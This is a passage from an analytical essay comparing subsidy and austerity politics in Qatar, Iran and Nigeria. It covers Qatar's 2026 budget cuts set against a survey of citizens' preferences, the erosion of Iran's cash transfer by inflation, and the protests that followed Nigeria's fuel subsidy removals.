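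Another possible explanation is that Qataris did not know what a tax would cost them. No Gulf state had yet introduced VAT, and the experiment did not specify the kind of tax, so some people may have imagined one that only the rich would pay. The 2017 question was more specific, and support was highest among the richest citizens, who probably best understood what they were agreeing to, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, a sales tax takes a smaller share of a rich family's income than of a poor one's, and Gengler and colleagues add that the rich may expect to get more of the money back through their connections. Even so, almost 70% of people did not choose the tax.

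The marriage allowance may have scored low simply because the state pays it once, so married people have nothing more to gain from it themselves. Lavish weddings are also controversial in Qatar, and some people think families should spend less on them instead of asking for more help. Interviewers in the experiment did not say what each benefit was worth. Free education for several children may have beaten a wedding grant because it is worth much more money.

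The 2017 survey partly answers that objection, because respondents had to assume that every option would cost Qataris about the same. Even then, only half as many chose to pay for water and electricity as chose to give up allowances. This is the study's best evidence that people prefer benefits open to all, although it concerns only one such benefit.

Qatar's wealth makes it risky to apply the results to other countries. A family with an income near the average could pay an electricity bill without much hardship, and Qataris could accept a hypothetical tax more easily than poorer people facing a real one. Gengler and colleagues point out that wealth could also have the opposite effect, because austerity is harder to justify in such a rich country. The ranking of particular benefits may also differ elsewhere. Government jobs ranked in the middle in Qatar, where junior posts are widely available,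 but Omanis protested over jobs in 2011, 2018 and 2021.

### The cuts of 2026

The emir approved a 2026 budget with revenue of 199 billion riyals and spending of 220.8 billion ($61 billion), according to the Government Communications Office's *His Highness the Amir approves 2026 general budget* (2025). After the war with Iran began at the end of February, Iranian strikes on the Ras Laffan gas terminal knocked out 17% of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas (LNG), and Maher and Abouhassira (2026) report that repairs will take three to five years. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped most of the remaining exports. By August LNG exports had fallen by 96%, at a cost of about $24 billion, or roughly five months of government revenue, according to Reuters figures in Jewish Insider's *Qatar’s LNG exports plunge 96%, costing Doha $24 billion* (2026).

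That month the Financial Times reported that Qatar had cut foreign aid by about 85% and the budgets of state entities by up to 30%. The newspaper cited three unnamed people with knowledge of the cuts (Lion, 2026, *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict*), and the sums are not public. Tarik Yousef, an economist at the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, told the newspaper that officials were "seriously contemplating" substantial further cuts in 2027 if the crisis lasted into the final quarter, according to Outlook Business.

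Majed al-Ansari, an adviser to the prime minister and spokesman for the foreign ministry, responded for the government on 25 August. He called the 30% reduction a precaution and said it did not include salaries or capital projects, according to The Peninsula's *Talk of 30% budgets reduction related to precautionary measures* (2026). The Qatari newspaper Al Sharq reports that he described it as a cut to operating expenses. Madhyamam's *ബജറ്റിൽ 30 ശതമാനം കുറവ്* (2026), an Indian newspaper's account of the same briefing, adds that benefits would not be affected either.

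The table gives some idea of what happened next by comparing the finance ministry's accounts for the second quarter, from Gulf Times' *Q2 budget deficit hits QR21.2bn* (2026), with those for the third, from The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Billions of riyals | April to June | July to September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 25.6 | 17.1 | −33% |
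| Salaries and wages | 17.6 | 16.9 | −4% |
| Other current spending | 19.7 | 15.4 | −21% |
| Major capital spending | 8.7 | 6.9 | −21% |
| Deficit | 21.2 | 22.8 | +8% |

Spending on pay fell much less than other spending, as al-Ansari had promised. The total includes foreign state employees, so it could have fallen because some of them left, even if no Qatari earned less. Capital spending fell sharply even though al-Ansari had said projects were exempt. The war may have delayed contractors and materials, and capital spending often varies from one quarter to the next. Some of the fall in current spending may be seasonal, since schools close for the summer.

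The government had ample savings to draw on. Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026) reports a deficit of 54.3 billion riyals for the first nine months, or about $15 billion. That is 3% of the half a trillion dollars in Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which holds more than $1.4 million for each citizen. When Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates imposed an embargo in 2017, the fund brought home more than $20 billion to steady the economy. The government could therefore afford to leave salaries alone, whether or not it feared how citizens would react to a cut.

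### How far the cuts match the survey

The deepest reported cut was to spending abroad, which is broadly what one would expect from the survey. Gengler and colleagues had warned that rulers would risk losing public support if they kept up discretionary spending while asking ordinary people for sacrifices. But the item that scored −0.24 was about political and military involvement in foreign crises. Qataris might have been more supportive of food aid or hospitals abroad, which the survey did not cover.

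Protecting salaries also fits public preferences, since only 6.8% of people had preferred to cut them. The government's treatment of allowances fits less well, because the August assurances covered benefits in general, even though marriage and social allowances were among the benefits Qataris were most willing to lose. The measures reported that month also did not include a new sales tax, the most popular choice in 2017.

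The cut to operating budgets is the hardest to compare with the survey, and probably the most important for citizens. If it included the ministries that run schools and hospitals, it affected the two services that Qataris most wanted to protect. A clinic can keep all its nurses on full pay and still run short of supplies or postpone repairs, which patients would notice only gradually.

Foreign aid also looks less like the main cut when measured in dollars instead of percentages. Even if Qatar had been giving $1.5 billion a year, an 85% cut would save less than $1.3 billion a year. Current spending other than pay fell by almost as much, $1.2 billion, from one quarter to the next.

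Where the cuts match the survey, public opinion need not be the reason. Foreign aid is easy for any government to cut quickly, because the people who lose it live elsewhere and the cut requires no new tariff, tax office or change to anyone's contract. A government that knew nothing about its citizens' preferences might well have cut aid first. It might also have protected salaries to keep local businesses going during a war, much as the Saudi government had a reason to restore pay in 2017 when demand was weak.

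Some evidence suggests that cutting aid was a real sacrifice for Qatar's rulers. *The War Exposes the Limits of Qatari Power* (Guzansky, 2026) lists foreign aid among the ways they turned gas wealth into influence abroad. Giving up most of this aid suggests that they put domestic needs first, but it does not suggest that public pressure was the reason. They also kept other sources of influence, including their role as mediators between Iran and the United States.

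The survey was also nearly ten years old by then. Since 2017 Qataris have lived through the embargo, the pandemic, a World Cup and Iranian missile strikes, any of which could have changed their views on defence or foreign spending. The government's priorities may have shaped public opinion rather than followed it. People who have had free schools and clinics all their lives may value them highly because the state has always provided them.

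A longer shortage that forced the government to choose among the benefits that citizens themselves receive would provide stronger evidence. If it then cut wedding grants or introduced a sales tax before charging citizens for electricity, it would be following the order that Qataris gave in 2016 and 2017. Charging for electricity first would count against the idea that citizens' preferences limit what the government can do.

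## Iran: a universal cash transfer worn away by inflation

In 2010 Iran had about 75 million people and far less oil and gas income per person than Qatar. It also had no savings comparable to the sovereign wealth fund that Qatar could use to cover its lost gas income. Oil and gas still supplied around 65% of Iran's government revenue, and the government passed much of the benefit on as very cheap energy. In December 2010 it replaced most of that benefit with a monthly cash payment to almost everyone. The payment stayed the same for more than a decade while prices rose, and by 2024 it would have bought less than a twentieth of what it bought in 2011.

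### The December 2010 reform

The energy subsidy was mostly income the state gave up by selling fuel and power at home for much less than the export price. *Iran’s Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014) puts it at more than $70 billion a year. *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform* (Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin, 2011) estimates that the price rises removed $50 billion to $60 billion. Farzin was the deputy minister who ran the reform, so this account is well informed but hardly neutral. The richest tenth of Iranians gained about 2.5 times as much per person as the poorest tenth from cheap energy and bread, and about 15 times as much from cheap petrol. But these goods made up over 6% of the poorest tenth's spending and only 2% of the richest tenth's, so a price rise without compensation would have hurt the poor most.

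Iran's government began planning these cuts when oil revenue was very high, whereas the Gulf governments after 2014 were short of money. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad took up the idea around 2007 because he wanted to redistribute income. Parliament passed the law in January 2010. It required the government to raise fuel prices to at least 90% of the export price over five years. The government could spend up to half of the net proceeds on households, and the rest would help companies and cover the state's own energy bills.

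The government first intended to pay only poorer households. Millions of people filled in forms about their income, but officials had no tax records good enough to check the answers. They also worried about angering the heaviest energy users, so they let anyone living in Iran apply.

From 19 October 2010 the government deposited two months of transfers in special bank accounts, province by province, and froze the money until prices went up. News media reported each day which provinces had received their deposits. By the eve of the reform, over 61 million people could see the money but not withdraw it. At 9 p.m. on 18 December Ahmadinejad announced on television that the reform would start the next day. Rationed petrol rose from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre, and petrol beyond the ration from 4,000 to 7,000, or about 70 US cents. Bread prices doubled, and other energy prices rose by up to nine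 times.

Each person received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, and the payments soon reached about 95% of the population. A family of four got 1.82 million rials, around 60% of the minimum wage and 28% of median spending. Net of higher energy bills, the payment equaled 44.3% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 3.2% for the richest, according to IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*.

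Salehi-Isfahani credits the compensation with preventing the riots that much smaller fuel price rises have caused elsewhere. The money in the accounts probably mattered, since people had good reason to doubt official promises. But fear could also explain some of the calm. Senior officials had warned against protests, and a year earlier the security forces had crushed mass demonstrations over Ahmadinejad's disputed re-election. Truck drivers did protest when the government planned to raise the price of diesel 22-fold, and they got the increase limited to nine-fold.

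### Poverty, inequality and work

Salehi-Isfahani measured poverty with Iran's national household survey, using a line of $5 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. The share of people below it fell from 10.2% in 2009 to 5.1% in 2012. The Gini coefficient for spending, which is 0 when everyone spends the same and 1 when one person does all the spending, fell from 0.421 to 0.375. Over those years, spending at the 10th percentile rose by 30%, spending at the 90th fell by 7%, and the median barely changed.

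The cash transfer does not account for all of the fall in poverty. The rate had already dropped to 7.8% in the survey year 2010, which ran to March 2011 and included only three months of payments. The fall in inequality fits the timing of the payments better, because most of the drop in the Gini coefficient came in 2011, the programme's first full year. The economy was also stagnating by then, so it is hard to find another explanation for such large gains among the poor.

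Many Iranian politicians said that the payments made poor people lazy. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2017) tested this claim in two ways. The first test compared households that registered early with the roughly 30% that registered late and waited three months for their first payment. If cash makes people work less, the early registrants should have reduced their hours first, but hours and employment changed in much the same way in both groups. The second test relied on the same sum being a large addition to a poor family's income and a trivial one to a rich family's. It also showed no general fall in work, and service workers seem to have worked longer, perhaps because some of them put the money into a business. In the first test, however, young wage earners cut their working week by about nine hours when the payments reached them, though the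 second test showed no such drop.

Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour (2020), in *Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran*, applied similar methods to the poorest 40% of households. They found that the cash increased food spending, both in amount and as a share of total spending, and that people ate more protein. In the poorest tenth, red meat consumption rose from 90 to 229 grams per person a month.

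The comparison by income is weak in both studies because a household can look poor after one bad year and will then tend to recover with or without a transfer. Some of the rise in meat consumption, and perhaps in working hours, may be recovery of this kind. The comparison by registration date avoids this problem, but late registrants received back pay, so those who trusted the government could have started working less before the money came. The researchers reply that poor families could not have borrowed to do so. The results also cover only the first year or so, when few people could have been confident that the payments would last.

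### How the payment lost its value

The law gave households a share of the proceeds without fixing a sum or linking it to prices. In practice, the share did little to limit payments. In the Iranian year 2012/13, the higher prices raised 303 trillion rials, but the cash payments cost 413 trillion, over a third more. The government printed money to cover the difference.

This added to the inflation that was eroding the payment, but other causes were probably more important. Prices rose at an annual rate of 40% in the first months after the reform, before inflation fell back. Inflation surged twice more, after tighter sanctions halved oil exports and after the rial collapsed in September 2012. The cash programme's deficit was about 1% of GDP. A subsidised housing programme, also financed by printing money, had cost nearly twice as much as the cash programme's combined deficits over three years.

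The value of a fixed payment in year t, as a percentage of its value in 2011, is

V_t = 100 / [(1 + π_2012) × (1 + π_2013) × … × (1 + π_t)]

where π is each year's inflation rate. From 2012 to 2015 the rates were 27.3%, 36.6%, 16.6% and 12.5%, so prices rose by a factor of 1.273 × 1.366 × 1.166 × 1.125 = 2.28, and the payment kept 100 / 2.28, or 44%, of its value. The table uses the World Bank rates in FRED's *Inflation, consumer prices for the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

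| Year | Consumer prices (2011 = 100) | Value of 455,000 rials, in 2011 rials | Share of original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 100 | 455,000 | 100% |
| 2015 | 228 | 200,000 | 44% |
| 2019 | 436 | 104,000 | 23% |
| 2024 | 2,245 | 20,000 | 4.5% |

HistorySaid's *Iran, Islamic Republic of Inflation Rate 2020s* gives a rate of 42% for 2025, which would bring the last figure down to about 3%. The payment kept 48% of its value between 2012, when sanctions cut oil income, and 2017, so it narrowly fails the test for a durable benefit.

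Inflation cut the payment's value without a vote or a decree. Preserving that value would have required a decision to raise the payment every year, and with oil income falling, no government wanted to make it. Saudi Arabia added a supplement to its Citizen's Account when global inflation rose, and Alaska's dividend varies from year to year, but Iranians received the same nominal amount each month.

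The new energy prices were also fixed, so inflation eroded them too, and households recovered some of what they had lost. Ahmadinejad talked of increasing the transfers fivefold, and even his supporters in parliament became unwilling to approve further price rises. By 2014 energy prices had fallen by over 60% relative to other prices, and people who used a lot of energy had regained their old advantage. World Bank figures show poverty rising from 20% in 2011 to 28.1% in 2020, using a higher line of $6.85 a day. The shrinking transfer must have contributed, but so did sanctions and, in 2020, the pandemic.

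Open attempts to reduce the programme met far more resistance than its erosion by inflation. President Hassan Rouhani, who took office in 2013, tried several times to remove richer households. Parliament changed the law in 2016 to exclude people with high incomes, but the government still lacked the tax records to identify them (Sinaiee, 2025, *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts*). In December 2017 Rouhani's draft budget proposed ending the payments, but parliament overturned the plan. According to IGC, the proposal may have helped set off the protests that spread through Iranian cities that winter. By then, inflation had already cut the payment's value by more than 60%.

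### November 2019

The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and set out to stop its oil exports. In 2019 inflation reached 40% and the economy was shrinking. On 15 November, again overnight, the government raised the price of petrol from 10,000 to 15,000 rials a litre for the first 60 litres a month, and to 30,000 for anything beyond that.

Officials said all the proceeds would go to about 60 million people in poorer and middle-income households. A person living alone would get 550,000 rials a month, then just over $4, and larger families would get less per head. For a driver living alone, this would offset the price increase on about 72 litres of fuel a month. People who drove little stood to gain, at least until higher transport costs raised other prices.

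Protests began within hours and spread to more than a hundred towns and cities. Some demonstrators blocked roads or burned banks and petrol stations, and many called for the end of the Islamic Republic. The government shut down most internet access for about a week, and security forces fired on crowds.

The number of people they killed is still in dispute. Amnesty International had documented 304 deaths by May 2020 and later raised its count to 324. This is a minimum, because it includes only deaths Amnesty could verify, and the authorities threatened families who spoke out. In December 2019 Reuters reported about 1,500 deaths, citing three unnamed interior ministry officials. The government denied that figure, and it is impossible to check. In June 2020 Mojtaba Zonnour, the head of parliament's national security committee, gave a figure of 230, though he had an obvious reason to give a low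 one.

The government started the payments within days and kept the higher prices. Officials had announced the extra cash, which nearly doubled the transfers, together with the new prices, so the protests probably made them pay sooner rather than winning a new benefit. Mostafavi-Dehzooei and colleagues, however, describe the extra cash as a response to the unrest.

The contrast with 2010 suggests that people value promised compensation much less than money they can already see. In 2019 the government had not run a long publicity campaign or put deposits in people's accounts beforehand, and people knew from experience what inflation did to a fixed payment. But economic conditions were also very different, since incomes had been growing in 2010 and sanctions had made many families poorer by 2019. The price of petrol explains why the protests began that night, but not why so many people demanded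 a new political system.

### The end of cheap dollars for food importers, 2022

After the American withdrawal, Rouhani's government had also tried to hold down food prices by selling importers dollars at 42,000 rials each. By May 2022 a dollar cost almost 300,000 rials on the open market, so an importer who bought a million dollars at the official rate saved about 258 billion rials and could keep part of that saving by selling the food at close to market prices. The policy used about $100 billion of foreign currency over four years. Food prices still rose almost fivefold between May 2018 and May 2022, faster than prices in general, according to Tajmazinani (2024), in *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform*.

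President Ebrahim Raisi ended the cheap rate for most of these foods in May 2022, but kept it for the flour in traditional bread. He replaced the older cash payments with 4 million rials a month for each person in the poorest 30% of the population, 3 million for the next 60%, and nothing for the richest 10%. As in 2010, the government deposited the first two months' money in advance. In real terms, the larger payment was worth about 75% of the 2011 payment and the smaller one 56%. Like the original payment, neither was linked to prices, and by 2024 their real value had fallen to 39% and 29% of the 2011 level.

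Prices in cities rose by 11.5% in the month after the change. To estimate what would have happened without it, Tajmazinani took an average of the three previous months' inflation, with the latest month counting three times and the one before it twice:

(3 × 3.7 + 2 × 3.2 + 1.2) / 6 = 3.1%

The reform would then account for about 8 percentage points of that month's inflation in cities and, by the same method, nearly 13 in the countryside. These estimates are crude because the war in Ukraine was raising food prices worldwide and the Iranian government had also increased salaries and the money supply. But those causes would not explain why prices rose most for goods that had just lost their subsidy. The price of cooking oil nearly tripled, and milk, cheese and egg prices rose by almost half.

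An average city household in the poorest tenth received about 9.8 million rials a month from the new scheme, roughly a third of its spending. An average city household in the second-richest tenth received 10.5 million, or 6% of its spending, which was less than the extra rise in prices. Tajmazinani concluded that poorer households gained at first but that inflation would cancel the gain within months.

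Scattered protests over food prices broke out that May. A much larger movement began in September after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police. Its main demands concerned women's freedom and the political system, and subsidy reform cannot explain it.

### Coupons, a collapsing currency and war

By early 2025 inflation had reduced the value of the payments to $5 a month or less per person. President Masoud Pezeshkian's government had set aside about $4 billion for the payments that year, compared with at least $30 billion in the programme's first year, though the fall in the rial exaggerates the difference. The government still planned to remove another 18 million better-off people from the programme, Sinaiee reports.

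That December the government introduced a third petrol price of 50,000 rials a litre for drivers who used more than 160 litres a month. Everyone else kept paying the 2019 prices. The lowest, 15,000 rials, was now worth about one US cent.

On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran closed their shops because the rial was plunging. It had lost over half its value in a year when Iran fought a twelve-day war with Israel and United Nations sanctions returned. Students joined the merchants, and by 5 January the protests had reached 27 of Iran's 31 provinces, according to Firstpost.

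The government then announced that it would end a remaining $10 billion import subsidy and give the money to about 80 million people as monthly credit, as reported in Newser's *As Economic Protests Spread, Iran Offers $7 Monthly Stipend*. Each person would get 10 million rials a month, worth about $7, while basic needs could cost over $200. Recipients could spend the credit only on certain goods. Officials also promised to raise a separate payment of one million rials in line with inflation, according to News On AIR (2026), India's public radio news service. Neither the 2010 nor the 2022 scheme had included such a promise.

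This reform cannot have started the protests, because it came a week after they began. The new petrol price came two weeks before the protests, but it affected only heavy users, and the merchants' complaint was about the currency. Demonstrators were soon calling for the fall of the Islamic Republic, a demand that food credit could not meet. Security forces killed thousands of people, most of them on 8 and 9 January. The government put the death toll at 3,117, while HRANA, a US-based rights group, had counted about 7,000 dead by February.

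Ending the import subsidy raised food prices. Financial Tribune, an Iranian business newspaper, expected the effect to last two or three months, as it had in 2022, but war broke out at the end of February, before that period was over. By May food cost about 130% more than a year earlier, according to *Iranians Struggle For Their Daily Bread As The War's Economic Costs Rise*. That increase includes the jump in January, so it reflects the reform as well as war and sanctions. Aslani (2026), in *From Removing Preferential Currency Rates to Raising Gasoline Prices*, blames the government's price policies for deepening inflation. He writes for an opposition website, and the currency's collapse before the reform suggests that he gives these policies too much weight. The rial fell again later in 2026 as Washington prepared new sanctions, according to Sharifi's *Iran's Currency Plunges As Washington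 Readies 'Economic D-Day'*.

During the war a kilogram of rice cost 3 million rials, according to DW, so a month's credit of 10 million rials would buy just over three kilograms. In October, *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026) reported that the government was late with a promised increase and was tightening the rules, which could exclude 15 million people. That figure comes from the same opposition website and may be too high, though it is in line with the earlier plan to drop 18 million. By the end of the month the government was preparing larger coupons while an American naval blockade squeezed the economy, according to *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (Republika, 2026). The International Monetary Fund projects inflation of nearly 69% for 2026. After a year at that rate, the credit would have to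 rise to almost 17 million rials to buy the same amount.

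## Nigeria: a fuel subsidy restored after a strike in 2012 and removed in 2023

Nigeria's government ended its petrol subsidy overnight in January 2012 and again in May 2023. Unlike Iran's government in 2010, it did not pay people beforehand either time. In 2012, a general strike forced it to restore more than half of the subsidy within about two weeks. In 2023, the price of petrol roughly tripled, and the unions called off their strike before it began.

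### Who gained from cheap petrol

Nigeria exports crude oil, but its state refineries barely worked for decades, so it imported most of its petrol. The government fixed the pump price below the cost of importing. Private importers bought petrol at the world price, sold it at the official one and claimed the difference from the government. After 2016 the state oil company, NNPC, did nearly all the importing and deducted the cost from its crude oil earnings before passing the rest to the treasury. *Fuel subsidy reform in Nigeria* (Adekaiyaoja, Nwagbo and Thibos) puts the cost of the subsidy at about $74 billion between 2005 and 2021, and another $9.7 billion in 2022. The 2022 figure was more than four times the health budget (Steadman, Tindall and colleagues, 2024, *Towards sustainable fuel subsidy reform in Nigeria*).

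Much of this money went to people who did not need it. Houeland (2022), in *The social contract and industrial citizenship*, cites an IMF study of developing countries in which the richest fifth of people used 43% of the fuel and the poorest fifth 7%. Smugglers also took a share, and in 2016 about 80% of the fuel in neighbouring Benin reportedly came illegally from Nigeria. People interviewed by Steadman and colleagues said Nigeria's petrol imports fell by around a third after the 2023 removal, though some of that fall must reflect Nigerians driving less. In 2012 a parliamentary investigation found that importers had inflated volumes, claimed twice for the same cargo and collected money for petrol they never delivered.

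In a 2018 survey of 16,000 adults, under 30% supported cutting the subsidy, according to *Fuel subsidy reform and the social contract in Nigeria* (McCulloch, Moerenhout and Yang, 2021). Nigerians without cars still paid for petrol through bus fares and food prices, and by one estimate 84% of households and businesses relied on their own petrol or diesel generators for electricity. The state gave most people little else, so many regarded cheap petrol as their rightful share of the country's oil wealth, even though shortages often forced them to pay more than the official price.

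### January 2012

In October 2011 the finance minister, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, announced that the subsidy would end the following April. The subsidy accounted for about a third of the government's spending budget that year. Officials were still talking to unions and other groups when President Goodluck Jonathan ended it on 1 January 2012, three months early. The price of petrol rose from 65 to 141 naira (about 87 US cents) a litre. A bus driver in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, said his daily earnings after expenses had fallen from at least 1,500 naira to 500 or less.

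Protests began the next day under the name Occupy Nigeria, with the largest in Lagos. On 4 January the Nigeria Labour Congress (NLC), the main union federation, called a general strike starting on 9 January. currentaffairs.ng's *Occupy Nigeria* reports that security forces killed at least 11 protesters. A common placard read "Kill corruption, not Nigerians". Protesters knew that importers were stealing from the subsidy, but thought the government should prosecute the thieves instead of charging everyone more.

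On 12 January PENGASSAN, the union of senior oil staff, threatened to shut down oil production. Oil supplied about 80% of government revenue and 90% of exports, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Nigerians Protest Removal of Fuel Subsidy, 2012*. Houeland reports that Jonathan invited the unions to negotiate only after this threat. On 16 January he set a new price of 97 naira, and the unions suspended the strike.

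The oil workers never carried out their threat. Bassey (2012), in *A smouldering rage; Disappointment and anger at strike suspension*, noted that oil kept flowing while the rest of the economy shut down. The threat may still have achieved more than the Kuwaiti oil workers' strike of 2016, because it added to a national strike over the price of fuel, which everyone paid.

The settlement reversed 44 naira of the 76-naira increase, or 58%. Many protesters had wanted the old price back and thought the unions had betrayed them. Some accused union leaders of taking bribes. Houeland considers bribery likely but doubts that it decided the outcome.

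The government put savings from the smaller subsidy into a programme called SURE-P, which offered buses, grants for pregnant women and temporary jobs. Members of parliament later alleged that 500 billion naira of the savings never reached the programme. Oil revenue then fell, and SURE-P closed in May 2015. The lawmaker who had led the investigation into importers' fraud went to prison for taking a bribe from an oil businessman.

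### May 2023

Bola Tinubu, then an opposition politician, wrote in 2012 that ending the subsidy "breached the social contract with the people". On 29 May 2023, in his inaugural speech as president, he said that "the fuel subsidy is gone". The price of petrol rose from about 185 naira a litre to around 500 within days. The Nigeria Labour Congress called a strike for 7 June, but a court forbade it and the union backed down after talks with the government.

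Part of the subsidy remained, however. In June 2023 the central bank let the naira fall, which made imported petrol more expensive, and NNPC did not pass on the full cost. In December the World Bank estimated that pump prices were about 100 naira below the 750 naira needed to cover costs. NNPC closed this gap only in the autumn of 2024. allAfrica's *World Bank Acknowledges Poverty Increase in Nigeria* puts the total rise in pump prices by that October at nearly 488%.

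The table gives approximate prices, with dollar values at official exchange rates. The last row is the ceiling NNPC was aiming for, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Forecloses Return of Petrol Subsidy* (2026).

| Date | Naira per litre | US cents per litre |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 65 | 40 |
| 1 January 2012 | 141 | 87 |
| 16 January 2012 | 97 | 60 |
| Early May 2023 | 185 | 40 |
| July 2023 | 617 | 80 |
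| October 2024 | 1,030 | 63 |
| October 2026 | 1,350 | 100 |

In dollars, petrol cost the same in early May 2023 as in December 2011, but drivers had not received the subsidy continuously. The price had reached 145 naira by May 2016, and Houeland reports that the government removed and restored the subsidy several times after 2015. The table also suggests that the weak naira caused much of the later price increase. In October 2024 petrol cost about as much in dollars as under the 2012 settlement, but Nigerians earned naira, which was worth about a tenth of its 2012 value.

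### Wages and the protests of 2024

The unions turned to demanding higher pay, and in October 2023 the federal government agreed to give its workers a temporary supplement of 35,000 naira a month. In July 2024, a few weeks after a brief strike that shut down the power grid, it agreed to raise the national minimum wage from 30,000 to 70,000 naira a month. The old wage would have bought 162 litres of petrol in early May 2023, and the new one bought 68 litres in October 2024. Most Nigerians work informally and have no employer who pays the minimum wage.

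The NLC's president, Joe Ajaero, said the unions had accepted 70,000 naira because Tinubu had offered not to raise petrol prices in return. When NNPC raised them that September, Ajaero called it a betrayal.

In August 2024 young Nigerians protested under the slogan #EndBadGovernance, and their demands included the return of the petrol subsidy. Amnesty International counted at least 24 deaths and blamed the police, who denied responsibility. The authorities charged dozens of protesters with treason, including children, whom they later released. Tinubu refused to restore the subsidy, and the NLC did not call a strike in support.

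### How many households received cash

Tinubu's government promised 25,000 naira a month for three months to 15 million poor households. It planned to fund the payments with an $800 million World Bank loan that predated the subsidy's removal. Steadman and colleagues report that by December 2023, six months after the price rise, only 1.5 million households had received anything. In January 2024 Tinubu suspended the minister responsible over an instruction to send 585 million naira of grant money to an official's private account. She denied wrongdoing.

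The cash transfer programme later expanded. By August 2026 it had paid 10.43 million households, and over 7.1 million of them had received all three instalments, according to World Bank figures in allAfrica's *67.2m Nigerians Covered By Cash Transfers Amid Transparency Questions* (2026). The government says it paid out over 600 billion naira in three years (Agbo, 2026, *FG says cash transfers have reached more than 10m households*), which averages less than 60,000 naira per household.

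Even the full 75,000 naira would have covered the price increase on only 89 litres of petrol, which in October 2024 cost 845 naira a litre more than before the subsidy was removed. A family that used a litre a day in a small generator would have spent the money in three months, while the higher price was permanent.

The official counts may also be too high. In 2026 the auditor-general told parliament that nobody could verify that 33.75 billion naira sent to 3.3 million households in 2023 had reached genuine recipients, according to allAfrica's *Auditor-General Queries N33.7bn Cash Transfer Amid Rising Poverty* (2026). The Guardian Nigeria's *World Bank* reports that social protection covered only 6% of people in 2025 and cost 0.14% of GDP. The number of households paid is much larger, but the figures are compatible because most of those households received only a few instalments.

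### What remained in 2026

Removing the subsidy helped public finances. The revenue that federal, state and local governments share rose from 7.6% of GDP in the first eight months of 2024 to 9.5% in the same period of 2025, according to the World Bank's *Bringing the Reform Gains Home* (2025), which credits the end of the subsidy, better tax collection and higher oil output. Households have seen little benefit. A Nigerian campaign group cited by Pan African Review found that states had shared 14 trillion naira of subsidy savings without much improvement in public services. The World Bank projected that the number of poor Nigerians would rise from 87 million in 2023 to 139 million in 2025, though the fall of the naira and food prices also contributed.

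The war with Iran pushed oil above $100 a barrel in 2026, while Nigeria's budget had assumed $64.85, according to Arise News' *World Bank Urges Nigeria To Save Oil Windfall, Rebuild Buffers*. Nigeria therefore earned more from crude, but its citizens, no longer protected by the subsidy, paid more for petrol. On 8 October the presidency ruled out restoring the subsidy. NNPC's filling stations would instead sell petrol at cost, as allAfrica's *NNPC Retail Forgoes Petrol Profit Margin to Offer Some Support* (2026) reports. At the end of the month the government began paying poor households 50,000 naira ($37) a month, according to Premium Times' *FG begins N50,000 monthly cash payment to vulnerable Nigerians* (2026). The payments are twice the earlier monthly sum and began less than three months before a presidential election.

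Tinubu's main challengers in that election, due in January 2027, say they would restore the subsidy (Onukwue 2026, *Fuel subsidy becomes Nigerian election battleground*). One of them, former vice-president Atiku Abubakar, previously supported removing it.

### Why the second removal lasted

Weaker public finances explain why Tinubu wanted to end the subsidy, but not why he succeeded. The subsidy was a similar burden before both attempts to remove it, at about a third of budgeted spending in 2011 and a third of revenue in 2022. Government debt was much higher by 2023, but Tinubu's predecessor, Muhammadu Buhari, had faced nearly the same finances in early 2022 and ignored a legal deadline to end the subsidy.

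Tinubu also removed the subsidy on his first day in office, whereas Jonathan had been president for more than a year and a half when he did so. The Guardian Nigeria's *Anatomy of reform* argues that a sudden removal gave opponents no time to organise. But Jonathan's removal was also sudden, and it was public knowledge in 2023 that the budget funded the subsidy for only part of the year. Tinubu's mandate was not especially strong either, since he had won a disputed election with 37% of the vote.

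Agreement among politicians is a better explanation. In 2012 opposition leaders joined or supported the protests. In 2023 all three major candidates had promised to end the subsidy, so neither loser could easily lead a campaign to keep it. The issue returned to national politics once Atiku and others changed their positions, which suggests many voters had never been persuaded.

The unions had also lost much of their ability to mobilise the public. When the NLC called a protest over a price rise in 2016, few people came. In 2020 it accepted market pricing of petrol in exchange for promises that included repairing the refineries, and many young activists saw this as a second betrayal after 2012. But the unions could still shut down the power grid in 2024, and they chose to strike for wages.

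Repression probably discouraged protest too. In October 2020 soldiers fired on young people demonstrating against police violence in Lagos, and interviewees told Steadman and colleagues that this and the growing use of court orders had made Nigerians less willing to protest. Yet security forces also killed people in 2012 without ending the demonstrations, and thousands still protested in August 2024, though without a general strike or a major party behind them. The loss of this support seems the most convincing explanation, and repression a contributing one, but there are only two main episodes to compare.

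### Why distrust protects a wasteful subsidy

Poor people can reasonably support a fuel subsidy if they doubt that the cash replacing it would reach them. Economists often treat this support as a mistake, because the same money shared equally would give poor people more. By the IMF's figures, the poorest fifth receive 7% of the subsidy and would get 20% of the money if it were shared equally as cash, so they gain only if more than 35% of it arrives. The middle three-fifths receive about 50% and would get 60%, so they gain only if at least 83% arrives. The richest fifth lose in any case. These thresholds are rough, since the shares are averages across several countries, but by these figures a majority can reasonably prefer a wasteful subsidy if it expects officials to lose or steal even a fifth of the savings.

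Drivers and bus passengers can also check a pump price for themselves, whereas cash payments depend on a register, a budget and honest officials. At a workshop that Steadman and colleagues held in 2023, participants called Nigeria's register of poor households "chaotic".

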